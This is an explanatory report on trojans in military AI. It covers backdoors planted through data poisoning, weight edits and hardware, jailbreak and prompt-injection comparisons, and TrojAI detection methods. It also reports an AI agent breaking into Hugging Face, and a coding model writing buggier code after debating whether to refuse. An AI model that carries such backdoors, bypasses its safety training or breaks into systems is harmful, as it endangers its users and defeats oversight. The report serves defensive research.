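# Assuring that military AI systems are free of trojans: testing, standards and standardised mitigation

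## What is a trojan in an AI model?

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in an AI model. When an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a page of text. On other inputs the model works much as its buyer expects. Researchers also call a trojan a "backdoor".

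Armed forces have reason to worry about trojans because, like many other organisations, they obtain models from others. An adversary who tampered with a model before they received it could choose when it fails. The checks a defence organisation can run before deploying a model depend on how trojans get into models, and explaining that requires some background on how models learn.

### How a model learns

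An image classifier is a mathematical function. It takes in the numbers that make up a picture and returns a probability for each label it can give, and the label with the highest probability becomes the answer. Between input and output lie layers of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers typically start from random values, run the model on a large set of examples with answers attached, and let an algorithm adjust the weights so that the model's answers move closer to the attached ones. If $F_\Theta$ is the model with weights $\Theta$, and the training set pairs each input $x_i$ with a label $z_i$, training searches for

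$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_i L(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

where $L$, the loss, measures how far the model's answer lies from the label.

That formula does not check whether the labels are true. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba et al., 2020) describes an attacker who adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign". The ordinary stop signs keep their correct label. The weights with the lowest total loss then classify a plain stop sign correctly and a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. A large network has enough capacity to learn both rules.

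An attacker can plant a trojan in a model by poisoning its training data. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences against trojans, also lists malicious code and direct changes to the model's weights as ways to plant one.

### The stop sign with a yellow sticker

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) carried out this attack on real photographs. Its networks are tiny by today's standards, but it is still the easiest case to follow from start to finish.

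The BadNets paper describes a user who wants a traffic sign detector and pays a trainer to produce it. The user specifies the architecture, meaning the number and type of layers, and the trainer sends back the weights. Before accepting them, the user measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images the trainer has never seen. A malicious trainer may do anything during training, but the finished model must have the specified architecture and pass the accuracy check.

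The researchers started from a US dataset of 8,612 images in which each sign had a box drawn around it and was labelled as a stop, speed limit or warning sign. To poison an image of a stop sign, they copied it, pasted on a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, scaled to fit the sign, and changed the copy's label to "speed limit". They then trained a standard detector on both the clean and altered images. They repeated this with two other triggers, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower.

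| Model | Average accuracy on clean images | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Because they tested only one sign, this shows that the trigger can work in the physical world, but not how often it does.

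In a network with a similar trojan, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The other neurons behaved the same with or without the trigger.

Those neurons matter when a second user downloads the trojaned US model and adapts it to Swedish signs, retraining only the last layers on clean Swedish images. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a model adapted from a trojan-free original. On signs with the trigger, it scored 61.6%, against 70.2% for the trojan-free model, so the trojan survived in a weaker form. The attacker could lower accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1% by multiplying the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before release, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

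### Why an accuracy test misses it

The user tests the model as a sensible buyer would, but the test misses the trojan because every image in the validation set is clean and none sets off the planted rule. A larger set of clean images would measure clean accuracy more precisely but would still contain no yellow squares. To catch the trojan by running the model, the tester would have to include the trigger, which only the attacker knows. The trigger can also be very small. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner of the image was enough, and the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

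The traffic sign averages obscure a drop in accuracy on clean speed limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A tester with a copy of the same model trained without the trojan might have noticed the drop. But a buyer who had such a copy would not need the suspect model, and without one, a weak score on one class looks like ordinary imperfect training.

Because one number cannot describe a trojaned model, researchers report two. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the trojan behaviour occurs. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the formula for the common case in which the attacker wants every triggered input to receive one target label $y_t$:

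$$ASR = \frac{|\{x \in D_{nt} : f(T(x)) = y_t\}|}{|D_{nt}|}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $D_{nt}$ is the set of test inputs whose true label is not the target. Inputs with the target label are excluded because classifying a speed limit sign as a speed limit sign is no evidence of an attack. The yellow-square model had a clean accuracy of 89.3% and an attack success rate of 90.3%. The same two measures apply to language models, for which *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) counts the share of triggered inputs where the model's output matches the attacker's target.

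An attack success rate also needs a baseline, because a trigger can cause errors in a clean model too. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore also computes both measures on a clean model, using the same triggered inputs. In one variant of the traffic sign experiments, any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker. The yellow square cut the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the trojaned detector's from 86.4% to 1.3%. Eight points of the trojaned detector's drop therefore came from the square itself, and the rest came from the trojan.

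Most published attacks aim for a high success rate without reducing the model's accuracy on clean inputs, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* points out that this aim has also shaped the defences. An attacker who can wait for the right moment may accept a lower success rate.

### A military example, and the TrojAI programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has a programme on trojans. Its web page, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a hypothetical classifier that sorts people into possible soldiers and civilians by whether they wear fatigues. An attacker could trojan it to classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. As with the stop sign, the attacker would add pictures of soldiers wearing the patch to the training data and label them "civilian".

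Once the system in this example is in the field, the attacker doesn't need to break into the camera or the computer. Someone only has to sew on a patch. IARPA explains that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or the errors will show up in everyday use and make people suspicious. The attacker would therefore avoid a patch that friendly troops wear every day and choose one that appears only when the attacker wants it to. Because the attacker also picks the label, the same method could make the model label civilians as soldiers.

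IARPA set up the TrojAI programme to find out whether anyone could detect trojans in a finished model. It announced the programme in February 2019, and work began in 2020. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes the original plan as a two-year effort. In 2022 the agency extended it to more kinds of model and to mitigation (attempts to disable a trojan while keeping the model useful). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, was one of the evaluators and ran the research teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 23 January 2026), covers models for images, text, cybersecurity and game-like control tasks, and includes a good deal about what did not work.

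### Four problems that resemble a trojan

**Adversarial examples.** These are also small changes to the input that make a model give a wrong answer, but the model has not been tampered with. The attacker searches for a change that fools an already trained model. In the longer 2019 version of the BadNets paper, Gu, Liu and colleagues explain that only a trojan requires a maliciously trained network. Controlling the training lets a trojan's author choose the pattern, such as a plain yellow square, while someone looking for an adversarial sticker has to use whatever pattern the search finds.

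Trojans are much harder for a tester to distinguish from adversarial examples. Reese and colleagues note that if a patch on an image flips the model's answer, either one could be the cause, and that researchers have even used adversarial patterns as triggers. The TrojAI evaluators tried to train their test models to resist adversarial examples so that the planted behaviour would stand out more clearly, but they report that the confusion persisted throughout the programme.

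A trojan can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary error. A network that keeps misreading one category may contain a trojan, or its developers may have trained it badly. False alarms of this kind were a major problem in TrojAI, and the research teams had to build filters to remove them. Part of the difficulty is that a trojan is by definition planted on purpose, and intent leaves no separate trace in the weights. A model can also learn by accident a shortcut that an attacker could exploit (a "natural trojan"), which makes the distinction harder still.

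**Malicious code in a model file.** Some model files can carry program code that runs on the computer of whoever opens them. Investigators have found such files in public model repositories, and according to Reese and colleagues, the files did not depend on hidden triggers. This is a conventional security problem, and malware scanners can look for the code. A trojan of the BadNets kind changes the model's weights somewhat but adds no code for a scanner to find. An attacker can also hide behaviour in the model's architecture. TrojAI excluded that case on the grounds that a buyer can compare the architecture with well-known published designs.

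**Prompt injection** is an attack on language models, which take their instructions as text. An attacker puts an instruction into a document or web page that the model will later read, and the model acts on it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this works because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. The attacker therefore needs no access to the training, and a model with no trojan is just as exposed. The injected text has to express what the attacker wants, whereas a trojan's trigger can be a meaningless phrase that gets its effect entirely from the weights. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's view that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated".

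### The buyer's problem

TrojAI assumed that a third party builds the model and that the purchasing organisation has to validate it. Reese and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that organisations now get models from vendors or open repositories, or adapt a large model that somebody else trained. The buyer can then see little or nothing of the training data or the training process. The buyer has the model, some test data and an accuracy requirement, but the requirement offers no protection because a competent attacker designs the trojaned model to meet it.

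The assumption is favourable to the buyer in one respect, since it gives the buyer access to the model's weights. A customer who can only send queries to a model on the vendor's servers cannot examine the weights, and so cannot run many of the tests that researchers have developed.

Training a model in-house reduces the risk of a trojan but does not remove it. Modern systems need so much data, some of it from the open internet, that Reese and colleagues think it almost certain that no developer can validate every example. A defence ministry that trains its own model on such data knows more about the process than a buyer would, but the data may still include examples that someone else planted to create a trojan.

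## How could a trojan get into a military AI system, and has it happened?

Many people help build and deliver a model before a soldier uses it, starting with those who collect its training data. Anyone who can change the data, weights, code or hardware along the way may be able to plant a trojan.

Suppose an army wants one model to pick out armoured vehicles in drone footage and another to summarise intelligence reports. For each, a contractor would probably download a base model that someone else trained on public data, train it further on military examples (fine-tuning), and install it on a server or on a chip inside the drone, where it would receive updates for years.

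### Public data and downloaded models

Poisoning public data takes less access than any other route, because the attacker only has to publish something and wait for a developer to collect it. Commercial language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn partly from public text. ExecutiveGov, a US news site on government contracting, notes that the Pentagon is already adopting commercial models through its GenAI.mil platform, so a stranger's web page could affect a model that soldiers use. Images are just as exposed. ExecutiveGov describes an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in the pictures developers use to train target-identification systems.

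The attacker has easy access but can't control whether or when the poisoned page is used in training. A developer's filters may remove it, and the next training run may be months away.

An attacker can also take over a source that developers already trust. Some large datasets are spread across many web domains, whose owners sometimes let them lapse. Reese and colleagues recount a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference in which Will Pearce pointed out that an attacker could buy a lapsed domain and put new content there. Developers who still download from that address would then train on the attacker's files, without the attacker having to break into any system.

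Checking the data by eye may not reveal the poisoning. Reese and colleagues cite one method that poisons a dataset without making any single example look suspicious. Another uses an everyday object, such as a red car, as the trigger. The attacker leaves the pictures unaltered and mislabels some of the ones that show red cars.

An attacker who wants more control can poison a whole base model and offer it for download. That takes an account on a model repository, enough computing power to alter a model, and some way of getting people to choose it. The PoisonGPT demonstration used a name close enough to a real one that a careless user might download the tampered model. One upload could affect many projects. Reese and colleagues describe an attack on image encoders, the part of a vision model that turns a picture into a numerical summary. The trojan carried over to several tasks that used the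 same encoder.

### The contractor, the weights and the architecture

A contractor who fine-tunes the model has the same opportunity to plant a trojan as the malicious trainer in the BadNets experiments. An honest contractor can also deliver a trojan unknowingly, because language models often learn from ratings in which people mark the better of two answers, and the contractor may buy those ratings from someone else. Reese and colleagues cite an experiment that planted a kind of universal password in models of up to 13 billion parameters (here, weights) by mislabelling about 5% of the ratings. A prompt containing the password got past the model's safety training. Another study found that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to cause harmful behaviour when the model was trained with a cheaper, popular method of learning from ratings.

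Someone with write access to the finished weights can insert a trojan without the training data. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which appeared shortly after BadNets, demonstrated an attack in which the attacker generates artificial examples from the model, designs a trigger that strongly activates particular neurons, and retrains the model using both. A systems administrator could do this, as could an intruder who swaps the file somewhere between the developer's server and the army's.

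Less commonly, an attacker hides a trojan in the model's architecture by writing the malicious behaviour into the code for a standard building block, such as the function that determines how strongly a neuron responds. The attacker then has to get the buyer to accept that code along with the weights. Retraining the model would not remove the trojan, because retraining changes the weights, not the code.

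### Platforms and insiders

Many organisations keep their models on somebody else's computers. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in SAP's AI service that let them reach customers' private files. They also found weaknesses at Hugging Face, a public model repository, that let them into public and private models. Reese and colleagues think faults of this kind would allow an attacker to modify the models.

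An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited* reports that OpenAI later traced the break-in to two of its own models, which it had been running in an internal test. SAN reports no change to any hosted model, but a contractor might well get a base model from Hugging Face, and the break-in shows that outsiders can get into its systems.

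An army that runs models on its own servers avoids sharing them with outsiders, but Reese and colleagues warn that a compromise inside the organisation could have the same results, and an insider already has a login. The closest public example is from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, where an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by manipulating code. The details are limited, since Reese and colleagues rely on a Reuters story that cites a Chinese news outlet. Their other insider cases, at Tesla, Google and Yahoo, involve alleged theft.

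Theft is also the main worry about foreign intelligence services. *OpenAI και Anthropic*, from the Greek news site Newsit, relays a Financial Times story on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, which put both companies at, or slightly below, the third of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can fend off ordinary attacks but remains exposed to espionage by the most capable states. Planting a trojan is harder than stealing a copy of the weights, because the spy also has to put the altered version back without anyone noticing.

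### Chips and updates

A trojan can also be split between a model's software and the chip it runs on. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes such an attack by researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida. In the software, they changed the weights of at most three neurons so that they produced unusually high values whenever the trigger appeared. With this change alone, the model misclassified fewer than 1% of triggered images. In the chip, they added one small circuit to detect the high values and another to push the output towards the attacker's label in response.

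With both the software and hardware halves in place, the simplest version of the attack worked on every triggered image in four test datasets. Two trojan detectors that examined the software found nothing, because the software alone caused no misclassification. An attacker would need to tamper with the model and have access to the chip's design house or foundry, so the attack would suit a state better than a lone hacker.

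Cruder hardware attacks need no trigger. University of Toronto researchers showed they could flip individual bits in a graphics processor's memory, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that this could cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. This is sabotage rather than a trojan, and an operator would soon notice that the model was getting nearly everything wrong.

A trojan can also arrive in an update, because an acceptance test covers only the version that the army tested. Anyone who can ship an update could add a trojan to it, including an attacker who breaks into the supplier. In May 2026 GitHub, the code-hosting company, confirmed that a poisoned add-on for a programming tool on one employee's device had given attackers access to about 3,800 internal repositories. According to VentureBeat, a new wave of a software worm that security firms link to the same group appeared on the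 same day and forged valid cryptographic provenance, the digital evidence of where a program came from. The attackers were after code, but a model update may pass through the same tools and rely on the same evidence.

Some language models work as agents, which use tools and keep notes between tasks. Reese and colleagues describe attacks that put false records into an agent's memory, in one case simply by interacting with the agent. Other attacks use invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of coding assistants. These attacks don't change the model's weights, so they fall somewhere between a trojan and prompt injection. For the army, the effect could be much the same as that of a trojan, since the system has changed since the army tested it.

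*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) ranks data poisoning above every other route for the largest general-purpose models. That ranking seems right for the model that summarises intelligence reports. But if the contractor trained the vehicle detector mostly on the army's own footage, the contractor, the base model and the chip look like bigger worries than poisoned data from the open web.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

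In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study that made poisoning public data look much easier. The researchers put a trigger word, "sudo", into training documents so that a language model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the word appeared. Banerjee and Aarne report that 250 documents were enough to teach this behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

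The surprising part is that the number did not grow with the model. Larger models usually train on more text, and a common assumption was that an attacker would have to poison more of it. If 250 documents are enough regardless, the poisoned share shrinks as the training set grows, and inspecting samples of the data becomes less useful. Take an imaginary collection of one billion documents that includes 250 poisoned ones. A reviewer who reads a random million of them has roughly this chance of seeing even one:

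$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{10^9}\right)^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-0.25} \approx 22\%$$

The reviewer would still have to recognise it.

The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of today's leading models, so ExecutiveGov extrapolates when it writes that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size". The trojan also only made models produce gibberish, which is of little use to an attacker except as a way of putting a system out of action. The study did not show that 250 documents could teach a model to leave one particular convoy out of its summaries, or that the trojan would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

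Reese and colleagues cite a separate experiment that tested whether poisoning survives later training. Its researchers poisoned the initial training data with four aims, then put the models through standard safety training. When they poisoned 0.1% of the data, the effect was still measurable for three of the aims: making the model useless, shifting its stated beliefs, and getting it to reveal its prompt. The attempt to make it drop its safety rules did not last as well. The attack that made the model useless persisted even with 0.001% of the data poisoned.

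Those percentages are small, but they amount to far more than 250 documents. In the imaginary collection, if all documents were the same length, 0.1% would be a million documents and 0.001% would be 10,000. An attacker with a large network of websites might manage the smaller number. Two separate questions are whether the effect of 250 documents would last through later training, and whether a few hundred documents could plant any behaviour subtler than producing gibberish.

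Being larger does not seem to protect a model from poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than the smaller ones.

### Has anyone found one in the wild?

TrojAI's researchers tried their detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. Reese and colleagues add that most public cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple poisoning attempts. These findings are only mildly reassuring. The search could find only what the detectors could detect, and according to the same report, traditional detection is computationally infeasible for today's large language models. An attacker who had trojaned a military model would also have little reason to leave a copy in a public repository.

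Outside the laboratory, people have used public data to try to influence what AI models learn. Spammers have tried to shift what Gmail's filter treats as spam. ExecutiveGov describes research on the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research found popular chatbots citing domains with links to the network. The chatbots may have found those pages through web searches, so the citations alone don't prove that the material was in their training data. Neither case involved a hidden trigger.

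### DeepSeek R1

The evidence for the best-known claim of a real trojan in a major model is much weaker than the claim's reputation suggests. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* that the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 dropped its safety rules when a user's request mentioned Pliny by name. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published a GitHub collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) for more than 25 models. The request worked without a live internet connection, so the two concluded that R1 must have learned from the collection during training, and they called this a real-world case of data poisoning.

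R1 may well have trained on that collection, but Figueroa and Pliny show no training data and no confirmation from DeepSeek. The item they label "confirmation" is a social media post by Figueroa himself. They also don't report trying the same request with an invented name in place of Pliny's, which would have been a simple control. If R1 had dropped its rules for the invented name too, the request would have been working as an ordinary jailbreak, whatever R1 had read. Even if R1 did learn from the collection, publishing a set of jailbreaks is quite different from planting a trojan on purpose.

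Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless state as fact that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1. Their source is the same post, so their report adds no independent evidence.

### The Chinese coding models

The evidence on Chinese coding models is harder to dismiss because it includes measurements. In May 2026 the US defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and an American one, Claude Opus 4.6. *What's in America's Code?* (Booz Allen, 2026) reports more than 2,800 trials. In the technical appendix, Booz Allen counts 3,389 runs in the full experiment, of which it scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities because of refusals.

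The main part of the experiment resembles a search for a trigger. Booz Allen gave each model the same programming task, such as building a console for administrators, with an opening line that varied only in whom the code was for. The 27 versions included a US federal agency, a Chinese government agency and a local football fan site as customers, and one version named no customer. Booz Allen then scored the code for security flaws. In a separate set of tasks, it asked the models to help US agencies on subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

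| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the code was for a US federal agency | Refusals of China-related tasks for US agencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Qwen3-Coder's score more than doubled. A trojan triggered by "US government" might produce that result, but Booz Allen does not claim to have found one. It says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and that it did not see the models insert backdoors into code. The headline of its 5 June press release makes a stronger claim, that the Chinese models "produced and obfuscated" vulnerable code (Booz Allen, 2026). Fox News asked the four Chinese developers for comment and got no reply.

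Conflicting training may also make a model's work worse without anyone intending it. Booz Allen could read the reasoning text that MiniMax M2.5 produced before its answers. On one air-defence task, the text cited a rule against helping with military activities and went back and forth over whether to refuse. The model then wrote the code anyway, with more bugs than usual. An American agency would still end up with insecure code, even if nobody had planned it.

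The chart compares the federal-agency wording only with the version that named no customer. Booz Allen also ran the tasks with a Chinese government agency named as the customer, and those results could help a lot in identifying the cause. If Qwen3-Coder's code got worse in those runs too, the model would probably be reacting to government work in general, and most of the case for a trojan aimed at Americans would disappear.

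The sample is also fairly small for so many conditions. Spread evenly over five models and 27 wordings, the 1,016 scored runs come to seven or eight per combination, although Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times. DeepSeek's 5% could easily be chance. Qwen3-Coder's 130% is harder to attribute to chance, but someone else needs to replicate it. The refusal results are also inconsistent, because Booz Allen writes in the appendix that every Chinese model refused the China-related tasks "in all cases", but its chart shows DeepSeek refusing 8%.

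Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from US government work, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that the company sells AI evaluation services. Booz Allen's own results also don't consistently favour US models, since Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five, below Claude's.

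### Eclypsium's hardware demonstration

Also in 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that it could change a model's answers by altering the weights while they were in a computer's memory. CNN reported, in a story carried by Scripps News, that the tampered model gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another demonstration, a model told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

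The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach either a data-centre server's data processing unit, which takes over jobs such as networking and encryption from the main processor, or the small controller used to manage the server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the data processing unit, the attacker can read and change the server's memory. Eclypsium says that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing.

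Nvidia, which makes the platform that Eclypsium used, replied that it had found nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Two independent hardware experts told CNN that the findings were credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attack fundamentally the same as others that access a computer's memory directly. In a related conference talk, Eclypsium researcher Stas Lyakhov demonstrates a way past the check that is supposed to stop an Nvidia data processing unit from starting up with tampered software, and then an attack from that unit on the host computer.

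The stored copy of the model can stay clean, so a defence ministry could test the weights thoroughly on delivery and still end up running different ones. The demonstration shows what is possible on a badly configured system, and CNN reports no use of the method against a real target.

### What nobody knows

Researchers have planted trojans through data, weights, architecture and chips, and attackers have broken into hosting platforms and software suppliers. Nobody has publicly confirmed a hidden trigger in a model that an armed force was using. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Coder are suspected of containing hidden triggers, and the evidence is stronger for Qwen3-Coder.

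A military AI system could have contained a trojan without any public trace of it. The trojan might stay dormant until the attacker chose to use it, and a military that found one would have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee and Aarne describe a trojan that stays dormant during the developer's own tests because it needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company.

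## How do tests look for a trojan in a finished model?

TrojAI's research teams had to judge finished models without seeing the training data or knowing the trigger. Most of their methods use either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a trojan in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly to search for a change to the input that would act as a trigger.

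### How to score a detector

A trojan detector takes in a model and returns a number, usually the estimated probability that the model contains a trojan. TrojAI first scored these estimates by cross-entropy. If a detector gives probability $p$ to the correct answer, its penalty for that model is $-\ln p$, so a confident mistake gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. A detector that answers 50% every time has an average penalty of 0.693.

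Reese and colleagues found that the early detectors were often right about which models were trojaned but gave poorly calibrated probabilities. The teams then spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities. The programme eventually switched to a measure called ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the models. If $s_T$ is the detector's score for a random trojaned model and $s_C$ its score for a random clean one, then

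$$\text{ROC-AUC} = P(s_T > s_C) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_T = s_C)$$

A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. At 0.92, the detector gives the trojaned model the higher score in 92% of random pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. A buyer with one suspect model still has to decide what detector score is high enough to reject it, and ROC-AUC doesn't help with that.

Small differences in ROC-AUC don't mean much. One of TrojAI's text rounds had 384 models in its test set. If half of them were trojaned, a score of 0.92 would have a margin of error of about 0.03.

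### Statistics of the weights

The simplest kind of weight analysis treats a model as a pile of numbers and asks whether the pile looks odd. The tester first computes a set of statistics for each layer, such as the smallest and largest weight, the mean and the spread. A layer's weights also form a matrix $W$, which the tester can factor as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Some detectors also use the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change slightly.

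Because none of these numbers reveals a trojan by itself, the tester computes them for many models known to be clean or trojaned and trains an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups. To test a new model, the tester then only has to run the same calculation once and give the results to the classifier.

A TrojAI team from the research institute ICSI built a detector of this kind. On small networks that classify PDF files as malicious or harmless, it scored 0.99 and checked all the models in about ten minutes. On a round of object detectors, which find and label several things in one picture, it scored 0.75 and took about 34 hours.

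The choice of statistics makes a large difference. On the same PDF round, a team from SRI International scored 0.67 with histograms of the weights and singular values. The team reached 0.80 with a neural network that read the raw weights and learned its own statistics, but the network needs too much memory to analyse large models. Analysing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights would take more memory than a 24-gigabyte graphics card has.

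*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) uses a more specific clue in the last layer of a classifier, where each label has its own row of weights. A trojan that works on every kind of input has to make the classifier assign all sorts of pictures to one label, so that label's row tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. The tester adds up each row and checks whether one total is far higher than the others. Natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the data, so a collection of known models still helps in setting the threshold. The argument is also weaker for a trojan that only has to make the classifier label soldiers as civilians, because it redirects just one class to the target label.

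### Why a known starting point helps

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) uses the weights themselves instead of summaries of them. Its classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is trojaned. A model can have millions of weights, and the tester may have only a few hundred example models, so the method discards most of the weights. It selects the 25 most informative blocks of weights, then keeps the 1,000 individual weights within them that best separate clean from trojaned models.

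This assumes that a weight in a given position does the same job in every model, which is often false. The neurons in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two of them, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, rearranges the weights in the file but leaves the model's function exactly the same. Two models trained from different random starting points will have neurons in unrelated orders, and an attacker could also shuffle them on purpose.

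One remedy is to sort the weights in each block by size, so that the classifier compares the largest weight in one model with the largest in another. Sorting makes the order of the neurons irrelevant, but it also throws away the information about where each weight was. These are the ROC-AUC scores with and without it:

| Models tested | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
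| Handwritten digits, small network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| German traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Small photographs in 10 categories, ResNet | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Small photographs in 100 categories, ResNet | Random weights | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TrojAI street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

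For models that started from random weights, the unsorted method's accuracy ranged from no better than guessing on the digits and traffic signs to perfect on the photographs in 100 categories. Sorting raised every score that was not already perfect. For models fine-tuned from a pre-trained one, the unsorted method was nearly perfect, and sorting made it worse. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so the neurons stay in place and their positions remain informative.

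A tester who has the original model can go further and subtract its weights from those of the suspect:

$$\Delta\Theta = \Theta_{\text{suspect}} - \Theta_{\text{base}}$$

This leaves whatever the fine-tuning changed, including any trojan it planted. Reese and colleagues say that starting from a single source model made detection "significantly easier", so TrojAI trained its models from scratch where it could. It couldn't afford to do this for language models. Every language-model round used fine-tuned copies of a known base, so the high scores from those rounds may partly reflect easier detection.

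A defence ministry that receives a model of unknown origin has no base model to subtract from it. Knowing the base doesn't fully solve the problem, because a trojan that was already in the base cancels out in the subtraction. If a contractor downloads a poisoned base model and fine-tunes it honestly, $\Delta\Theta$ contains only the contractor's legitimate changes, not the trojan.

### Spare capacity

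Weight analysis also gets harder when a network is much bigger than its task requires. Such a network has many weights that hardly affect its output, so a trojan can consist of many tiny changes spread among them, each too small to stand out from ordinary variation. If the task uses most of the network's capacity, a trojan has to change weights that matter to the task, which makes it easier to spot.

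When the ICSI team kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed but made the models larger, detection accuracy fell. Size alone may not explain the drop. A larger model yields more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and trojans seem to show more clearly in some architectures than in others.

NIST researchers studied the same idea in a toy network with six hidden layers of eight neurons each, which sorted coloured dots into two classes. They measured how much of each layer's capacity the network left unused. Planting a trojan changed this measure, and a trojan 2.25 times as large changed it 2.24 times as much for one class and 2.37 times as much for the other. But the researchers could compare the network with an identical one without the trojan, which a buyer wouldn't have.

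If capacity matters this much, a compact model that only recognises vehicles should be easier to check than a general-purpose language model. But developers often shrink models for small devices by deleting weights or storing them less precisely, and Reese and colleagues warn that this can mimic or obscure the traces of a trojan.

### Searching for the trigger

Weight analysis gives a buyer a score for how suspicious a model is, but it doesn't reveal the trigger. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct it. Neural Cleanse (2019), the best-known early method for images, is based on the observation that a trojan creates a shortcut. Making a clean model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign requires changing much of the picture, but adding a small yellow square is enough in the trojaned model.

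For each label $t$, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask $m$, which says which pixels to change, and a pattern $\Delta$, which says what colours to put there:

$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean pictures, $f$ is the model, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The pattern $\Delta$ replaces the original pixels where the mask $m$ is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. The first term is small when the altered pictures all receive label $t$. The second is small when the mask covers little of the picture, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An algorithm adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ step by step to lower the total, much as training adjusts weights.

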